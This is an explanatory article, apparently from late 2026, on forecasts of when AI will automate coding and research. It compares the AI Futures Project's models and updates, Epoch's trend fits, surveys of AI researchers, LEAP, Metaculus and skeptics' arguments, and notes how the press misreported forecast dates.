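Forecasters can't chart a company's willingness to fire its engineers, so they need a substitute they can quantify. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a human brain does and predicted that machines would match it by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI model to match the brain, and gave a median date of 2050. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) instead used METR's time horizon, which at least comes from tests of real AI systems.

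The time horizon is hard to turn into a date because nobody knows how long a horizon an AC needs. Kokotajlo's estimate was three years at 80% success until April 2026, when he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated at the time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

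The shape of the trend matters even more. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the group argues that the doublings must eventually keep getting faster. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's inputs gave an AC in 2029 if the doublings sped up and in 2034 if they stayed regular. He preferred the accelerating version for theoretical reasons, not because the measurements required it.

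*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more stand-ins in August: uplift among software engineers at the leading companies, and the revenue of the leading AI developer. That revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The update gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an AC would provide than what its time horizon or revenue would be, but uplift is much harder to measure.

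Kokotajlo got roughly the same date from all three stand-ins, which made him a little more confident in it. This agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

### The August 2026 calculation

The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. At 2x, AI adds as much as the engineers would produce alone, and at 20x it adds 19 times as much.

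Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling of AI's contribution every five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes when only one input changes.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
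|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, because the whole wait is proportional to it. If the doubling time is twice as long as Kokotajlo thinks, the AC comes 21 months later. If AI's present contribution is half what he thinks, the AC comes only five months later.

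The doubling time is the most important input, but nobody has measured it directly. The estimates start from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That works out at a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose intuition was that growth was slower.

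The surveys may be more useful for estimating the doubling time than for estimating uplift itself. If Anthropic's staff overstated AI's contribution by the same factor both times, the doubling time would still be correct. It would be too short only if they exaggerated more in the second survey, which is possible after the arrival of a model as celebrated as Mythos Preview.

The starting uplift has less influence on the date, but estimates of it vary so widely that the choice of estimate still shifts the date a lot. Raising it from 1.2x, the higher result in METR's experiment, to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported multiplies AI's contribution by 15 and brings the AC forward by 20 months.

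### What the full model adds

Unlike the simple calculation, the full model accounts for AI speeding up its own improvement. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upward as researchers find more efficient methods. Better AI writes code faster, which helps researchers find better methods sooner, and those methods produce better AI. The model also allows for slower growth in chips and staff, which would slow progress. The forecasters run it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and take the median result.

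The feedback from coding weakens as engineers get faster, because experiments still have to wait for chips. After an AC arrives, the model therefore depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. A SAR arrives when AI's taste matches the best human researcher's.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast good ideas become harder to find, and both rates are hard to estimate. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's inputs and better taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of AI's contribution to research typically took 20% longer than the last, so the acceleration faded. But in 38% of the runs, each doubling took less time than the last. Cotra and Naam disagree about much the same questions. The model calculates a date from each answer but doesn't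 show which answer is right.

The forecasting model can also leave things out. Until August 2026, it let an AI company benefit from a new method immediately, without first training an AI model with that method. Adding the training time made the fastest takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

### Has the trend already started to bend?

If AI is speeding up its own development, graphs of its abilities should curve upward. Epoch AI tested for this in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of its four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data, judged it by how well it predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

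On the three measures that had accelerated, two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also fit well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

Two straight lines imply that progress moved to a faster but steady pace in 2024, while the curves imply that it will keep accelerating. The two kinds of fit look similar over the period Epoch studied, but when extended to an AC they give dates that are years apart.

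Epoch's fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models to work within those limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

Kokotajlo leaned toward the straight lines at the end of 2025. He thought companies had got a temporary boost from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. METR's time horizons had shown no such slowdown by November 2026.

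### How the forecasters' dates moved

The group's median dates for an AC moved steadily earlier during 2026.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Most of the April change came from new METR data. Recent models had stayed on a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's August median is November 2027 instead of May 2028 because he relied on the full model rather than the simple calculation. He subtracted one month because Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that real progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

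The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an AC by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10% date was June 2027, only five months after Kokotajlo's, but his 90% date was October 2070.

The year before, the dates had moved later, mostly for reasons other than AI's actual progress. With Lifland's inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly more demanding than an AC. The model that replaced it in December 2025 gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before full automation. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and it had a bug that exaggerated AI's help in the intervening years. The other three years came from revised inputs, slower expected growth in chips and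 staff, and accounting for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

Lifland's own median was 2030 when the old model's output was December 2028, because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found. He says the later date now looks better.

### How the press garbled the dates

Voss reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (October 12, 2026) that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his January median as December 2030. The later date probably came from the group's website, which at the time showed results for Lifland's inputs by default. The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers attributed those results to Kokotajlo in early 2026, and the AI Futures Project published its correction months before Voss's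 article.

The starting date was wrong too. Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* came out was 2028, and 2027 was only the year he considered most likely. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% each to 2029 and 2030, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* made a similar mistake in reporting that the group had predicted fully autonomous coding would "likely occur by 2027".

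In April, Kokotajlo shifted his median for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half. By October, even an accurate report of the January forecast would therefore have been out of date, and a headline about a delay also had the direction of change wrong.

### The November 2026 update

The forecasters were surprised by the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that they inferred from METR's assessment. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

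Lifland and colleagues responded with several quick methods for dating a SAR, and they also reused the old model.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
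| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

For the last method, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about the right amount by November 2026. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because simulated futures that match both figures tend to have slower growth.

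The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. If a model gives under 4% probability to something that then happens, either the event was a fluke or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error and reached no firm conclusion. If the model is wrong, keeping only the few runs that match the speedup doesn't fix it, because those runs may match for the wrong reasons. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. Halstead mentions unpublished results in which the Claude model Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research problems with checkable answers, but Anthropic's own test of research judgment gave much weaker results.

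The simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several draw on the same staff reports or on METR's assessment. Davidson's model also assumes that software progress can keep accelerating without extra chips, which is disputed.

The update's forecasters all now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts assume that nobody, including companies and governments, substantially slows development on purpose.

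Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that when progress is accelerating, a small error in estimating the rate of acceleration can shift the forecast date a lot.

### Criticisms and replies

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence only about automating AI research. To match top experts in every field, AI may need data from outside AI research, which a brilliant AI researcher can't produce by writing code. Mowshowitz expects the step from a SAR to that level to be short, because a SAR could quickly build whatever comes next. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. This makes its 2027 dates for a SAR easier to defend than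 its dates for TED-AI.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. METR ruled out training compute as a major cause, but not the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would naturally give them more chips. This weakens Davidson's argument that Anthropic sped up without extra computing power. Tadepalli cites a model by Greenblatt in which twice the usual computing power for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

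Tadepalli's third argument is about the size of the uplift. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best AI. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up progress by only 10% to 12%.

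That figure is too low, as he partly accepts, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing the best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. Even so, 1.3x is far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's emoji polls. Multiplying his two factors gives about 1.4 times the old pace (1.24 × 1.12), which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but well short of a doubling. His explanation therefore works only if METR's central estimate is too high or there is a further cause, such as the change in training method that nostalgebraist suggests. If he is right, most of the speedup that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates did not come from AI.

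In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) challenges the measurements by comparing time horizons on benchmarks with new data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. He infers from Epoch's index that the best models should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1. OpenAI's internal figure implies that AI could reliably handle real tasks of only about 12 minutes, so the horizon inferred from the index is 133 times as long.

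Much of that ratio of 133 comes from the inference, because Astra's reported 70-minute horizon is about six times OpenAI's figure. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses himself. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length can't be done, no AI can reach 80% success on them.

If the gap between benchmarks and real work is fixed, forecasters could largely correct for it by requiring a longer time horizon for an AC. A growing gap would be a bigger problem, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The AI Futures Model now gives time horizons less weight than it did in 2025, but it replaces them with uplift, which is estimated largely by asking people how much faster they feel they work with AI.

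Only some of the model's inputs come from data. The rest are guesses that users can change, and the forecasters have never claimed that the model removes the need for judgment. In August, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, but their medians were more than two years apart. When a reader asked which future milestones would settle the difference, the reply was that they should discuss it more among themselves.

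## What do surveys of researchers and forecasting panels say?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters are a handful of people who work on this question full time. Larger groups mostly expect AGI much later. The 2,778 researchers in the biggest survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and the median expert on LEAP's panel said 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. The median forecast on Metaculus was 2033 in February 2026, which is closer to the AI companies' forecasts.

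### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they have an interest in AGI. The survey received 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For 2023, Grace and colleagues increased the number of venues from two to six, and researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as the others.

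Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone then uses it, and they assume that science continues without a major disruption. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, a year after ChatGPT came out, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027.

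Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found that the average crosses 50% in 2047, so that date is not one a typical researcher named. The confidence interval around it is narrow because the sample is large, even though the researchers disagree enormously.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median estimate was 19 years, compared with 24 years when they asked directly about HLMI. This method uses the same kind of reasoning as Brockman's 80% and shares its weakness if the last part is the hardest.

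The newest survey of researchers dates from December 2024, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but OpenAI's agents solved one in the month the results came out.

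The surveys may also miss people with particular views. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), an online summary, pointed out that only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and suspected that people who don't worry about AI's risks had ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes a skew less likely in traits that can be looked up, such as seniority or country, but the people who didn't respond could still hold different opinions.

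### Why "every task" comes 69 years before "every job"

The 2023 survey's date for the automation of every occupation, 2116, makes little sense next to 2047. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

Different questions led up to the two forecasts. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, as well as a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They probably still had that last job in mind when they dated all occupations, whereas "every task" in the HLMI question is abstract enough to invite an answer based on a general impression of how fast AI is moving. Only the HLMI question assumed that science continues undisrupted, but that seems unlikely to explain a 69-year difference. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents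 imagined people still working in jobs such as the priesthood. If so, they ignored the instruction to leave aside jobs where being human is itself an advantage.

The answers about AI research show the same problem on a smaller scale. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task within ten years and 30% within 20 years. For the job of AI researcher, the medians were 5% and 10%. One job can't be harder to automate than all tasks, so at least one pair of numbers doesn't reflect what researchers believe. Both pairs are well below Clark's 60% for self-improving AI by the end of 2028, but the size of the gap depends on which question is used.

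Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far away when the survey supplied years and asked for probabilities as when it supplied probabilities and asked for years. Seeing 10, 20 and 40 years listed may have made 20 years look soon.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and combined the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast.

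| What machines can do | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 80% date for occupations is as late as 2843 because a minority of respondents gave almost no chance of full automation for centuries, which lowers the average probability. Averaging the years instead would skew the result even more. The mean number of years respondents gave for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000, because a few entered enormous numbers. Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 80% earlier than either of the others because he uses the median respondent at each date, which limits the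 effect of extreme answers.

He is only moderately confident that merging the two questions is an improvement, and a date between two contradictory answers may not reflect anyone's opinion. He also found that the press and other writers quote the date for tasks, 2047, far more often than the later date for occupations.

His more useful advice is to show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The summary "Researchers expect AGI in 2047" leaves out this disagreement.

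### LEAP's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP partly because nobody was tracking the full range of these opinions over time. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry, according to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute surveys the panel every month. Because many of the same people return, a shift in the results can show that they have changed their minds, which is hard to tell from the AI Impacts surveys.

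The AGI forecasts come from the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

Without the assumption that AGI comes this century, the experts' answers put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%). If the chance rises steadily between those years, it passes 50% around 2057. That date is approximate because it combines the group's median answers to two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other.

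Panelists were forecasting when a majority of their own panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it first does. The system has to be on sale, so an internal model like the one Altman expects by the end of 2026 wouldn't count. Panelists would also need evidence that it beats top professionals in every desk job, and collecting that for thousands of occupations could take years. An impressive product could also lead them to agree too early, but a delay seems more likely because the definition is so demanding.

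The Forecasting Research Institute also described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that reality most closely matched each one. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. In 2025, readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario is different from the probability that it will happen.

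One expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect none to. Another might be certain that 23% of panelists will call it rapid whatever happens. Both would answer 23%, but the second sees no chance of a majority choosing the rapid scenario. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and the forum post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

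The 2026 AGI question avoids this flaw by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but the forecast still depends on how future panelists interpret the definition. Even the institute isn't entirely consistent. The full definition refers to the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote in its results summary refers to "top human performance", a higher bar.

The panel's other answers help explain why its AGI date is so late. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. So the experts expect AI to do a day's programming fairly reliably about two decades before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. They apparently think AI will need that long to go from programming to beating good professionals in every office job, whereas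 Amodei and Kokotajlo expect AI that can program to speed up everything else.

They also seem to think that AI can transform the world without being AGI. In the same wave, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks electricity as a "technology of the century" and agriculture as a "technology of the millennium". The top level, "technology of the epoch", is for changes as big as the rise of humans. Experts gave a mean 35% chance that AI would reach one of the top two levels, while their AGI forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, since high answers pull up the mean. But the two forecasts don't conflict, because a technology can transform the world without outperforming people at office work, as agriculture did.

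The experts disagree with one another as much as the AI Impacts respondents do. In a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The event is well defined, so vague wording can't explain that much disagreement.

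### Superforecasters and Metaculus

The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the word "superforecaster". From 2011 his team competed in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions about elections, wars and the economy. Each year the team called the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. Many stayed accurate in later years, which suggests skill rather than luck. Most of the questions were settled within about a year, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like AGI decades ahead, so it is unclear how much of the skill carries over to AGI forecasts.

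Highly successful forecasters also disagree about when AGI will arrive. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's four-test definition. In early 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters that Eli Lifland helps to lead, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition.

The difference between the forecasts probably has two causes. One is that ChatGPT came out between them; Samotsvety's own dates had been considerably later in 2022. The other is that Samotsvety's members knew far more about AI. 80,000 Hours notes that the 2022 superforecasters lacked expertise in the subject and had made predictions about the growth of training compute that had already proved wrong. But people who choose to study AI are more likely to have thought it important to begin with, so Samotsvety's knowledge comes with a bias that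 is hard to correct for.

Metaculus has the same bias. Anyone can forecast there, and those who answer questions about AGI are mostly people interested in it. The site's combined forecasts have a good record on near-term politics and economics. In 2020 the median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later, before moving them earlier again.

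| Group | Date of forecast | Event | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task | Early 2030s |
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | Metaculus's four tests | 2048 |
| Samotsvety | Early 2023 | Metaculus's four tests | About 2029 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Metaculus's four tests | 2029 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2042 |

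(The LEAP date allows for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come before 2100.)

The definition makes the Metaculus median hard to interpret. A forecaster who expects AI to be able to do any desk job by 2029, but doesn't expect a robot to assemble the model car until 2035, should answer 2035. Another who expects AI to pass all four tests by 2028 should answer 2028, even if they think office workers will keep their jobs for another 20 years. The median combines both kinds of forecast. It could also shift by several years because of progress in robot hands, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI's ability to think.

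Comparing 2033 with LEAP's 2057 therefore exaggerates how much the two groups disagree. Passing four tests that a developer can prepare for, even with the car task included, is much easier than doing every desk job in the economy. It is unclear how much of the 24-year gap comes from the different definitions, because nobody has asked both groups the same question.

### Why company leaders expect AGI sooner

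Some of the executives' claims differ from the experts' forecasts only because the two groups define AGI differently. LEAP's experts could agree with Huang that an AI might build a short-lived billion-dollar app and still forecast AGI for 2050.

LEAP's experts disagree with Amodei about how fast AI will improve, and their different definitions of AGI don't explain the gap. His January 2025 forecast was for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" by early 2028 at the latest, which is close to LEAP's standard. LEAP also requires every desk occupation and a majority vote, which might add a few years. But the experts' forecast implies only a 20% chance by 2039, more than a decade after Amodei's deadline.

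People who believe AGI is near are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic in October, found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

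That difference could also have causes other than selection. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% named a task that takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Anthropic's employees have better models, and many of them write software, the work AI is best at. Their experience may be an early sign of what will happen in other jobs, or they may be wrongly assuming that it is. Sacher and colleagues can't separate these explanations. But they found that staff and the public draw a very similar link between AI taking over their own work and higher unemployment, so the two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

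*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many took the possibility seriously, though they disagreed about when it might happen. The sample is too small to show how common each view is.

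The broad surveys have the opposite selection problem. Their respondents are chosen for having published at top conferences, which a researcher can do by knowing one type of algorithm very well, without having looked at how fast the whole field is moving.

Respondents to big surveys also spend little time on each question. The contradictory answers about tasks and jobs look like first impressions, and Todd, who sits on LEAP's panel, calls his own 2025 forecasts for it "rushed". The AI Futures Project's members have spent years on their model, and that work has made their reasoning easy to inspect. They still disagree with one another, and a bad assumption could still lead them astray. But they avoid plain contradictions like those in the AI Impacts data, because the dates from a single model have to be consistent.

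The last difference is when people answered. LEAP's wave closed on May 11, 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, before GPT-6 Astra and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. METR's estimate led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027.

A new LEAP wave would probably bring earlier dates too, especially since Todd found that both experts and superforecasters have tended to underestimate recent progress. But the panel's views have changed slowly. Over nine months of rapid AI progress, from summer 2025 to spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89, which is close to where the experts had started. About three-quarters of the returning participants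 stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

After ChatGPT's release, the HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier in a single year. LEAP's experts see AGI as more likely than not by about 2057. If the events of summer and autumn 2026 moved that date earlier by the same amount, it would be about 2044, still 15 years later than the latest date in Hassabis's October forecast.

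## Why do some experts expect AGI to take much longer?

The surveys didn't ask researchers for their reasons, but the best-known skeptics have explained theirs at length. Some think today's AI lacks an ability that more of the same training won't provide. Others think AI does better on tests than it would in a real job, or that businesses will need decades to put it to use. Events in 2026 undermined the claim that language models can't solve new problems, at least in mathematics. The claim that AI changes the economy slowly has held up much better.

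### A missing ability

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training AI mostly to predict the next fragment of a text, which is how large language models (LLMs) learn. "We need the real world," he said at Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026). *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, transcribes an earlier talk in which he said an AI needs world models, consistent memory, planning and reasoning. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which lets a person or machine predict what an action will do before trying it.

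LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that LLMs can't really search for an answer and only produce one fragment after another. He considers step-by-step written reasoning a very inefficient workaround. His alternative, JEPA, learns from video. A generative model has to invent every detail of the next frame, including unpredictable ones, while JEPA predicts an abstract summary that leaves those details out. LeCun claimed at a conference in July that such models can already flag physically impossible events in a video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

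At the same conference, LeCun argued that a four-year-old has taken in as much data as the biggest LLMs, about 10¹⁴ bytes, mostly through sight. That is 1.7 megabytes per waking second, if the child is awake 11 hours a day. Much of this data is repetitive, though, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind also grow up intelligent on far less data, so the quantity can't be what matters, although touching and moving things might be.

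LeCun has a commercial interest in being right, because he left Meta to build world models at his own startup, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He also doesn't necessarily expect a long wait. He has said his approach could take five to ten years if everything goes well, the same range Hassabis gave for AGI in January.

Gary Marcus agrees that LLMs are not enough, but his remedy is to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the idea that bigger models alone would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed.

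Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his main reasons was that you can't tell a model something once and have it retain it. Hassabis also described this problem, known as continual learning, as unsolved.

Many researchers share this doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a March 2025 report. It found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

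The AAAI result is weaker evidence for a late date than it looks, because the question was about current approaches rather than timing. Someone who expects a new idea to produce AGI by 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". "Current approaches" also meant something different in early 2025, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning and large teams of agents. If those count as new approaches, the 76% could be right and AGI could still come soon.

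### How the claim has fared

If LLMs can only recombine what they have read, systems built on them should keep failing at problems unlike any in their training data. François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, designed the ARC-AGI tests to check whether AI systems can solve such problems. He used to think AGI was about ten years away, but during 2025 he cut his estimate to about five, after reasoning models began to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles.

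The newest version of his test stayed hard for AI models for only about six months. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the market research firm Forrester, the best models were scoring 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are a harder test because nobody knew the answers beforehand. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and its mathematical library confirmed the proof. Aaronson (2026) chose the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke at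 the expense of people who still call LLMs "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name that dates from 2021.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but gives several reasons not to see it as a step toward AGI. The first is that AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly supports this. Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and led Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

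VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also says people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. But it reports that a 16-year-old high school student solved several smaller conjectures that month by running AI from her laptop, so AI doesn't always need an exceptional mathematician's help.

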